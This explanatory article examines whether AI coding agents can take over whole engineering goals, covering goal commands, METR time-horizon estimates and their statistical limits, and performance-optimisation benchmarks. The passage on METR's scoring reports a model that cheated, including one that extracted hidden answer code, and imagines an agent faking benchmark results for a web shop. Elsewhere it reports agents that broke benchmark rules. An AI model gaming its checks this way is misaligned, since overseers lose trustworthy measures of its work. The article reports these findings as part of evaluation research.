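# Will AI agents take over whole engineering goals? The evidence on task length, open-ended problems and the division of labour

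## What it means to give an agent a goal instead of a task

Software engineers usually split a goal into small tasks before starting work, a step called task decomposition. "Make checkout faster" becomes a measurement, a change to the database, an edit to two files and a test, each small enough for one person to finish and another to check. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken over a growing share of these small tasks since GitHub previewed its code-completion tool Copilot in 2021. In spring 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each added a command to their programming tools that lets an engineer type the goal and leave the steps to the software. If that becomes the normal way to work, people could stop doing both the splitting and the small tasks by hand.

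### Agents, harnesses and checks

A language model on its own only produces text. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains how ordinary software, called the harness, turns that text into action. Before the user types anything, the harness gives the model hidden instructions, including a list of tools it may call, such as "read this file" or "run this command". When the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness carries it out and feeds the output back to the model, which then produces its next step. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results in this kind of loop. According to Willison, a crude harness takes a few dozen lines of code, and a good one takes far more.

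Any finding about what agents can do is a finding about a model and a harness together, because changing the harness alone can change the results. Lecture slides from UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised an OpenAI model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness.

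Engineers steer an agent with a specification, a description of what the software should do, which can be one sentence or many files. They also give it automatic checks, such as tests that compare the code's output with the right answer and benchmarks that measure how fast the code runs. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) contrasts these checks, which are fast and dependable, with reviews by a second language model, which cost more and vary from run to run. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction. And if the person never stated clearly what they wanted, no check can establish that the agent delivered it. Both problems can easily arise when a short request asks for a large result.

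### A slow checkout

Suppose that a web shop takes 900 milliseconds to respond when a customer presses "pay", and that the company wants a response in under 300. An engineer would go through roughly these steps:

1. Reproduce the delay on a test copy of the shop, with realistic numbers of customers and orders.
2. Measure it. Averages hide the slow cases, so engineers often use the 95th percentile, or p95: the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish.
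3. Locate the cause. Each request passes through the shop's own code, a database and outside services. Say that 500 of the 900 milliseconds go on searching the database for the customer's past orders, and another 250 on asking a tax service about each item in the basket, one at a time. Finding this out is bottleneck localisation.
4. Choose among fixes. An index, which works for a database much as the index of a book works for a reader, would make the search fast and each new order slightly slower to save. A cache, a store of recent answers, might be faster still but could serve outdated ones. Perhaps checkout doesn't need the past orders at all.
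5. Edit the code.
6. Test that checkout is faster and still charges the right amount.
7. Release the change, often to a small share of customers first.
8. Watch the live system, because real traffic differs from test traffic.

Only the fifth step is programming in the narrow sense. The wording of the engineer's request determines how many of the other steps go to the agent.

| Level | Request | What the person has already settled | How anyone can tell it is done |
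|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Add an index to the customer column of the orders table." | The cause and the fix | The index exists and the tests pass |
| Task | "The past-orders search takes 500 ms. Make it faster." | The cause | The search returns the same orders sooner |
| Measured goal | "Get checkout under 300 ms at p95 without breaking any test." | The outcome and how to measure it | A benchmark and the tests |
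| Open goal | "Keep customers from leaving at checkout." | The purpose | Sales figures, weeks later, and then only if little else has changed |

An agent could carry out the edit perfectly and still leave checkout at about 400 milliseconds. It would have completed the request without giving the company what it wanted, and someone would have to measure again, find the tax lookups and write the next request. An agent given the measured goal would do that work itself.

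The measured goal and the open goal are both goal-level requests because they state the outcome and leave the agent to find the steps. They differ in how hard the result is to check. Getting under 300 milliseconds is a verifiable task, since a program can check it quickly. Keeping customers is a judgement task, where experts must assess the quality of the work or it becomes clear only later. To keep customers, the agent would first have to work out whether speed is the problem, since they may be leaving because of the delivery charge.

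Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, propose a similar set of levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. At their Level 2, a tool turns the description of a function into code. Level 3 starts from a technical goal such as "add a caching layer", and Level 4 from a mandate such as "ensure the reliability of the payment service", which the system must turn into concrete goals. Their "goal" is narrower than the measured goal in the table, because anyone who asks for a caching layer has already chosen the fix. Their distinction between agency, the capacity to plan and act towards a given goal, and autonomy, the capacity to set the goals, is more useful here. An agent needs agency to bring checkout under 300 milliseconds, and it also needs some autonomy if the aim is to keep customers.

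OpenAI and Anthropic both sell commands built for measured goals. *Using Goals in Codex*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, uses the example of a slow checkout with a limit of 120 milliseconds. After an ordinary prompt, Codex takes the next step and waits. With a goal, it tests the result against the stated outcome and keeps working if the result falls short, so it would continue after a cut from 180 to 135 milliseconds. It stops when it meets the goal, the user interrupts, the budget runs out or it hits an obstacle it cannot get past alone. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model judges after each turn whether the goal's condition has been met.

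OpenAI's guide also shows how much the user still has to supply. A strong goal names the outcome, the evidence that will prove it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report. "Improve performance" leaves out nearly all of these, and the guide tells users not to set a goal with a vague end point. Lovin (2026), in *Give your agent a laboratory*, similarly warns people who still type "make it faster" without giving the agent a way to verify its work. In the checkout case, then, an engineer no longer has to say "add an index", but somebody has to pick the 300-millisecond limit and make sure a trustworthy benchmark exists. Codex will help draft the goal, but the guide still has the user review and tighten the draft before starting.

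### How the unit of delegation grew

The first widely used tools completed the line a programmer was typing, and soon whole functions. By 2024 developers were testing models on issues, which are programmers' written reports of bugs or requests for changes. In August 2024 OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems that people had screened for fairness. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of them, and leading agents passed 70% by mid-2025, according to Hassan and colleagues. They add that code that passes the tests often isn't good enough for a professional team to accept.

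In 2025, Codex could take a short task description, work alone for up to half an hour and return a full pull request (a proposed set of changes for a colleague to review), its makers said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Codex Team*. But the requests were still small. For performance work, OpenAI that year suggested prompts such as "Optimize this loop for memory efficiency", or a request for a faster way to batch the database queries in a given function. Both point to code that an engineer has already picked out, whereas the checkout goal of 2026 doesn't specify where in the code to work.

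Many programmers date the change in their own habits to the end of 2025. *November Inflection* (2026) singles out the combination of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, released that November, and the Claude Code harness. Usage figures from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, also show a shift. In March 2025 it had about two and a half times as many users of line completion as of agents, but by February 2026 it had twice as many users of agents as of line completion (Truell, *The third era of AI software development*). Cursor sells agents, and user counts don't measure the size or quality of the work delegated. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described larger assignments in a March 2026 interview (transcribed in Versolexis, *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*). He spoke of handing each agent a whole new piece of functionality,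 rather than a line or a function as before. Codex added the goal command on 30 April (Willison, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, 2026), and Claude Code added it in May.

### Four claims in one

The prediction that agents will take over whole goals bundles together several claims, and each could hold while the next one fails:

1. Agents can do the whole job, from finding the cause of the delay to a safe release.
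2. They do it reliably enough for people to leave them alone.
3. People therefore stop splitting goals and stop doing the small tasks.
4. All this happens soon, within a few years.

Capability and reliability require different evidence. To test capability, researchers can give an agent the slow checkout and see whether it ever gets it under 300 milliseconds, or estimate the longest task, in human working time, that agents complete half the time. To test reliability, they have to run the agent repeatedly and record who stepped in. An agent that fixes the checkout in ten runs out of twenty is capable of the job, but few companies would let it release changes unsupervised. Even a count of successes can mislead, because some of them needed human help. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own researchers' use of agents, found that people had intervened at least once in over half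 of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The third claim is about people and companies, and its "therefore" assumes that companies will stop splitting up work once agents can do it whole. A company might go on splitting it because it wants a named person to answer for each decision. Hassan and colleagues expect something like this because software goals involve priorities and trade-offs between different people's interests, which they think need an accountable human owner however good agents become. A company might also stop splitting work while agents are still unreliable, if failures do little damage and are easy to spot. Researchers can settle this with records of how engineers spend their days, but not with benchmark scores. The fourth claim rests on trends and dated forecasts, and every doubt about the other three also applies to it.

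Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses loops to describe how much control people keep over agents' work. In the "why loop", people decide what they want and review the result. Nested "how loops" inside it break a feature into smaller pieces and turn those into code. People can leave the how loops to agents or inspect every line that comes out of them. Morris prefers a middle course, in which engineers maintain the specifications and checks. When the output is poor, they fix those and leave the code to the agent. At the web shop, an engineer working this way would leave the orders table to the agent and spend the afternoon improving the checkout benchmark.

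### Where a small task goes

When people stop doing a small task, it may have disappeared, an agent may be doing it, or people may face it again when they check the agent's work. At the web shop, if no database specialist is involved, neither a person nor an agent has to write the note asking one to add an index. The agent still has to find the bottleneck, which takes computing time and can go wrong. The agent also chooses between an index and a cache, but a reviewer has to revisit part of that choice by deciding whether the cache could show a customer yesterday's price.

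Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic model on nearly the same distinction. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and verify the output, or let AI do it within a "chain" of steps and verify only the last. If an agent measures, locates, chooses, edits and tests, and an engineer looks only at the final change, four of those steps are not checked separately. In the model, the final check takes the same effort however long the chain is. This looks optimistic for software, because an engineer who did not locate the bottleneck may have to retrace part of the search before trusting the fix.

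Splitting a goal into tasks is itself work, and how much of that work remains when an agent takes on the whole goal probably depends on the goal's size. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, observes that a one-hour job such as debugging a single failing test can hardly be divided among people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project divides fairly well and may even benefit from a written plan. Cotra guesses that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody working on it needs the whole picture might take two months by itself. A checkout repair that takes a day or two is near the small end, so an agent that keeps the whole problem in view may have little use for a formal list of tasks, and much of the splitting could disappear. On large projects a person or an agent still has to do it, and some agents already divide work among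 copies of themselves.

Most practitioners' accounts from 2026 describe engineers having to check the work they delegate to agents. *Fragments* (2026) calls this "supervisory engineering", which means directing agents, evaluating their output and correcting what is wrong. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the most common observation at a June retreat of senior technologists was that agents produce code far faster than any team can come to trust it. One participant would hand over everything except the acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished work must meet. These are impressions from people who use agents heavily, and nobody at the retreat had data on how many defects human review catches.

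People also still did the work of splitting goals into tasks, at least early in the year. Thoughtworks reported that participants at an earlier retreat, in February, listed task decomposition among the work engineers do while supervising agents. The same month, Truell reported that agents wrote almost all the code for the developers at Cursor who had delegated the most. Those developers spent their time breaking down problems, reviewing results and giving feedback. Both accounts predate the goal commands by about two months.

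## How long a task agents can finish

If fixing the slow checkout would take an engineer a day and a half, one way to judge whether an agent could do the whole job is to check how often agents finish other jobs of that length. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published estimates of this kind, called time horizons, since March 2025. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length it completes four times in five.

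A time horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can run on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might take two or three hours to finish a task that takes a person 12.

### From stopwatch to curve

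METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result, and each must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes the next fault, counts as one long task.

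METR then pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of two, four and eight hours give a human time of four hours. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

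Next METR runs each agent on each task six times, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process, and records every run as a success or a failure. It fits a curve through the results. If *t* is the human time of a task and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it, the curve has the form

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is the agent's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the odds are even, so the left side is zero. At the 80% horizon, the odds are four to one.

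Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, roughly where the best public models were in early 2026. Going from 12 hours to an hour and a half takes three halvings, and the odds of success rise from 1 to 4. β is therefore ln 4 divided by 3, or about 0.46, and each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A three-hour task is two halvings below 12 hours, so the odds are about 2.5 and the chance of success is 72%. On a 40-hour task the chance is 31%.

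The curve is shallow, so a task thirteen times as long cuts the chance of success by little more than half. On the same curve, the agent would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate.

Even the 80% figure depends partly on the curve fitted to the results. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot follow the results on easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent has improved. If a new model solves some very long tasks but does no better on short ones, the fitted curve becomes shallower and can cross 80% at a shorter task length.

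### What a 50% success rate consists of

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can average together tasks the agent always completes, tasks it never completes and tasks it completes only sometimes. METR found this mix when it looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

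Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. Repeated runs of one agent on one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. For an engineer deciding whether to hand over the checkout, a second attempt therefore helps less than they would expect from the headline rate, because a job that failed on the first run may well be one that this agent always fails.

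It also affects whether splitting the job helps. If the 12-hour job is cut into four three-hour tasks, a naive use of the curve gives each piece a 72% chance of success and all four together about 26%, half the chance of the undivided job. Splitting a job cannot by itself make it that much harder. The estimate is wrong because it treats each piece as an independent random draw from all three-hour tasks. If the agent handles that kind of job well, it will probably complete all four pieces; otherwise, it is likely to fail on the same piece each time.

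The curve doesn't establish when in a task agents go wrong, either. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, it would complete 84% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 40-hour ones. The fitted curve gives 72% and 31%. Agents that get through the first few hours may become less likely to fail, or tasks of the same length may differ a lot in difficulty, so that the long ones agents complete are the easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) studies this by applying a statistical model to METR's public records of individual runs. Its results depend on assuming that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It notes that separate evidence is needed on whether the first three hours of a 12-hour task resemble a three-hour task. Finding out whether agents do better with whole jobs or with pieces would require giving them the same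 jobs in both forms.

### From minutes to a working week

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months across models released since 2019. At that pace, the horizon becomes three to four times as long each year. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds.

In January 2026 METR rebuilt the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These are some of its estimates:

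| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite. A doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about seven in a year, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about seventeen.

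Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to the figure in the table. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but when it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty intervals.

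Anthropic's Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The longer horizons in the table predate it, so they are probably somewhat high. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary from April, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

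By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, a test needs tasks on both sides of it. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation beyond the data, and two or three tasks can change it by hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

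In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably still could not fully and reliably automate research and development projects that take multiple weeks.

METR released a harder test on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended than the old ones and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. On tasks with checkable results, the update puts the strongest models' horizons near a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The models did much worse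 on the update's judgement tasks.

At the earlier rate of doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours in February to 40 hours, about a working week, by late September.

If the curve has kept the slope of the spring example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 12-hour job like the checkout about 69% of the time, up from 50%. Its 80% horizon would be five hours. On that slope, agents would reach 80% success on jobs of a given length three doublings after they reach 50%, or about eleven months later at the November rate.

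### How well the numbers hold up

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement, especially for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks as having times estimated by an expert because usable timings were missing. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Long tasks are hard to time because four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, and thirty such tasks would occupy one person for more than two years. The times that matter most for whole engineering goals are therefore largely informed guesses.

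*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, estimates how much such errors could matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend. This widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If the human times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

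The trend is more reliable than the levels because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which METR's published data cannot rule out. In that case, the long tasks would have taken the people who did the short ones more time than recorded, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

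The horizon levels have two known biases, in opposite directions. METR counts only successful human attempts, and people who gave up or got a task wrong might have needed much longer. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long as a guide to normal work, because its testers started each task without prior context. I would therefore read "12 hours" as somewhere between half a day and a few days of a newcomer's work, and put more weight on the rate of growth than on the levels.

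METR also assumes a straight-line relationship, in which each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data, and it better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for agents than two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

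This mostly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. The steady rise in ability therefore holds up despite their criticism, but the conversion into human hours is less reliable. They see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which went up to about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again beyond a day, a horizon could jump from one day to five with only a modest gain in ability.

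Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds that four reasonable statistical models fit the January data about equally well and agree about the past, but diverge strongly about the future. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. A doubling time is therefore a fair description of progress so far, and horizons at success rates above 50% deserve more caution than the 50% horizon.

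Some recorded successes are not real, because an agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and change scores where necessary. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. At the web shop, an agent could similarly recognise the benchmark's test orders and return a stored reply. The benchmark time would fall below 300 milliseconds, but real customers would wait as long as before.

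### A long task can still be a narrow one

A time horizon measures the length of tasks, while the web shop requests, from "add an index" to "keep customers from leaving", differ in how much the person has already decided. Longer tasks often leave more to decide, but not always. Translating the whole checkout system into another programming language, with every existing test still passing, could take an engineer weeks and leave almost nothing to decide about what the software should do. Working out whether customers leave because of slow pages or the delivery charge might take an analyst an afternoon, but no program could check the answer.

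METR designed its January suite around self-contained, well-specified tasks that can be scored automatically. Its results are therefore good evidence that agents can manage larger goals with measurable results, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the goal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first paper that uses the paper's title, similarly argues that the most important factor in month-long tasks is whether there is a test oracle, a dependable way to tell a right result from a wrong one. It predicts that within five years some models will succeed half the time on month-long tasks that have one.

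Some steps in the first section's checkout job are hard to include in such a test. An agent can reproduce a delay, find the cause and edit the code inside a closed environment, but releasing the change to a few customers and watching what happens needs real traffic and often other people's permission. METR found in its early work that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that their performance dropped substantially when it graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) contrasts projections from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show much shorter horizons on real work.

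METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor, who has little context, could do in two hours. Someone who has maintained the shop's code for years already knows which tables are large and which outside services are slow, and might need four hours for a repair that takes a newcomer twelve. An agent that took over the repair would replace four hours of that engineer's time, though METR's scale would count it as a 12-hour task. The scale is an even rougher guide outside software, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

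An agent may also be able to finish a long task but misunderstand what the person wanted. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but METR saw it occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On the checkout job, an agent might spend hours speeding up the product pages because it misread which requests the 300-millisecond limit covered.

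## Tests in which agents must find and fix slow software

An agent with a time horizon of a working week may still be bad at finding out why a checkout is slow, because a time horizon averages over many kinds of task. Several research teams have tested this skill directly by giving an agent a slow program, letting it change the code, and timing the result.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MicroPerf-Bench, the test most like the web shop. It uses microservice systems, which are applications made of separate programs that call each other over a network. Pressing one button can start a chain of these calls, and the cause of a delay may be several calls away from the page the customer sees.

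### Sixty-five slowed-down systems

Zhang and colleagues first looked for real repairs in more than 10,000 recorded code changes from 12 open-source systems. They found only 15 clean examples, because programmers tend to mix speed fixes with other work, so they created the faults themselves. They took seven open-source applications, including a demonstration bank, a hotel-booking site and a web shop called Robot Shop, and fixed their existing performance problems. Then they inserted one to three known design mistakes at a time, which produced 65 slow systems that still worked correctly. In one of these mistakes, the "chatty service", a program makes many small calls where one larger call would do, as with the tax lookup in the checkout example.

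Experienced engineers looked at 12 inserted faults mixed with 12 real ones, to test whether the inserted faults were realistic. They correctly told the two kinds apart in 47% of cases, about as well as guessing. They also named the inserted fault from the running system's behaviour in 81.5% of cases, so people can diagnose most of these problems when they have measurements. The engineers didn't have to repair anything, so there is no human score to compare with the agents'.

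Each agent gets the full code, the files that start the services and a script that simulates customer traffic. Its task is to reduce latency (response time), increase throughput and improve scalability. The prompt doesn't identify the fault or set a target speed. The agent has two hours and may rewrite code or merge and split services, but it may not add hardware, tune settings or switch off safeguards such as logging. Afterwards the test software rebuilds the system, checks that it still works and measures its average latency under the simulated traffic.

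The score is the share of the inserted delay that the agent removes. If *L*<sub>D</sub> is the latency of the slowed system, *L*<sub>R</sub> that of the clean original and *L*<sub>O</sub> the latency after the agent's changes, then

$$S = 100 \times \frac{L_D - L_O}{L_D - L_R}$$

with anything below 0 or above 100 cut off at those limits. A change that breaks the system or one of the rules scores zero.

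In one version of the bank, the inserted mistakes added four network calls to every money transfer and raised the average latency from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. An agent built on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, merged the extra services back together and combined the account lookups. After 26 minutes, the latency was 9.04 milliseconds. The agent had cut 4.77 milliseconds, which is 103.9% of the 4.59 that the mistakes added and counts as 100%.

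Partial repairs also earn points on this scale. Suppose the web shop's checkout would take 200 milliseconds without any faults, and an agent adds the missing index but overlooks the tax lookups. Latency falls from 900 to 400 milliseconds and the agent scores 71, although the checkout still exceeds the company's limit of 300 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues combined three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with three harnesses (Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands and OpenCode). Each of the nine agents tried every system three times. The best, GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, averaged 42.0, and the mean of all nine was 34.8. The 1,755 runs ended as follows:

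| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 293 | 16.7% |
| Partial recovery | 480 | 27.4% |
| Working, permitted changes but no speed-up | 478 | 27.2% |
| System no longer worked correctly | 201 | 11.5% |
| Agent broke a rule, for example by removing request tracing | 150 | 8.5% |
| System did not build or start | 142 | 8.1% |
| Timeout | 11 | 0.6% |

In 48.7% of the runs that scored zero, the agent's edits were correct but brought no speed-up. The same was true of 38% of the runs in which the agent delivered working code and kept to the rules. At the web shop, such a change would pass every ordinary test, and the company would need a load test to find out that customers were still waiting.

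About two runs in three brought some improvement on four of the seven applications, but only one in six did on the bank, Robot Shop and a social network. On Robot Shop, the application most like the checkout example, agents scored 11 on average, mostly because their edits made no difference. On the bank, nine runs in ten scored zero, so the repair described above was a rare success. About half of the bank's failures happened because agents deleted artificial pauses that the rules protected.

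Results also varied by type of fault. Agents did comparatively well on chatty services, where half the runs improved performance and 23% restored full speed, so an agent would have a reasonable chance of fixing the checkout's tax lookups. MicroPerf-Bench doesn't show how often agents would find the checkout's other fault, a missing index, because Zhang and colleagues removed ordinary problems of that kind before inserting their own.

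Results differed between repeated runs more often than on METR's tasks. In three tries, agents got both a zero and a positive score on between 23% and 51% of the systems, depending on the agent. Keeping the best of each three would raise the overall average from 34.8 to 53.7. A company with a slow checkout could do the same by using its benchmark to pick the fastest version, but it would have to pay for three runs and trust the benchmark.

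### Correct edits in the wrong place

Zhang and colleagues attribute the wasted edits to the agents being poor at locating bottlenecks. Their clearest example is a media-review service in which two inserted faults raised the average latency from 30 milliseconds to 4.3 seconds. One fault split the saving of a review into seven network calls. The other put a lock around five quick reads from a cache, so that only one request at a time could run them. The lock is harmless for a single visitor, but when many requests arrive together, each waits for all those ahead of it to finish their reads.

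DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, read almost all of the service's code and merged the seven calls into one. It also found the five reads and noticed that they were inside a lock, but it judged them fast compared with the network calls and wrote "Let me leave this as is." It finished in nine minutes, and the measured latency rose to nearly six seconds. In another run, the same agent reversed that decision and scored 100, so the repair was well within its ability.

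The agent's reasoning would have been sound for a service with one user. But how long requests wait at a lock depends on how many arrive at once, and the agent couldn't tell that from the code alone. Even one load test before the edit and one after would have exposed the mistake, as would a profiler, which records where a running program spends its time.

The 48.7% figure is still not a count of wrong diagnoses, because MicroPerf-Bench scores the final latency, not the agent's explanation of the fault. An agent can look in the right place and repair the fault badly. This seems to have happened with the faults that force traffic through one central service, on which agents averaged only 21.6. Zhang and colleagues report that agents often relieved only part of the constraint or moved the queue elsewhere. To separate diagnosis from repair, a test would have to score the diagnosis before the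 agent changed the code.

### What changes when agents measure

Although agents in MicroPerf-Bench could run the traffic script at any time, their step-by-step instructions covered reading, editing and reporting but not measurement. They had two hours per session but used an average of 8 to 18 minutes, depending on the agent.

On the hotel-booking site, an agent scored higher when it had a tool for measuring performance. The site had two inserted faults: one service made too many small requests, and services that had previously had separate databases now shared one. Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in its three ordinary runs. In both failures it worked from the code alone and left most of the database problem in place. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same agent a profiling tool that runs the traffic and reports where the time goes. The agent compared two versions under load,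 found latencies of 22.2 seconds and 10.8 milliseconds, and made the database its top priority. It repaired both faults in 14 minutes and scored 88.8.

Across all 65 systems, the profiling tool raised this agent's average score from 39.4 to 47.7, higher than any of the nine agents scored without it. Full recoveries rose from 22.6% to 30.8% of attempts, but scores fell on two of the seven applications. Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment only once, but the agent's three runs without the tool had all averaged between 37.9 and 40.2, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

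*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got more out of measurement by also making the agent keep working after it submitted a change. In each task, the agent must speed up an operation in a popular Python library, and a human expert has already written a faster version. The system profiles the program and gives the agent a short summary of the slow spots. When the agent submits a change, the system runs the tests the change affects, profiles the program again and sends the agent back to work, up to five times. It keeps the fastest correct version.

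With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, now an old model, the system matched the human expert's speed-up on 39.2% of the tasks in the GSO benchmark, compared with 19.6% for the same model in OpenHands. On 100 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, the share rose from 26% to 74%. The system also did better than the best of five separate tries by an ordinary agent, and cost less.

One of the GSO tasks was to speed up text replacement in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. About 80% of the running time went to creating small objects in the C code beneath the Python layer. Python's built-in profiler does not show what happens inside that C code, so an agent relying on it tends to stop after an easy improvement in the Python code. Given a profile that covered the C code, GPT-5.1 made two such easy improvements, then wrote a new C routine and refined it. Together, these changes made text replacement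 5.9 times as fast.

Persistence accounts for much of this. On GSO, the average speed-up grew from 2.5-fold after the first attempt to 6.4-fold after the fifth. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found in a small experiment that two more recent models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stop too soon. After an agent finished, a fresh session took over its code and a written summary of what it had tried. In all eight trials, the second session made the program faster again, by 2% to 148%.

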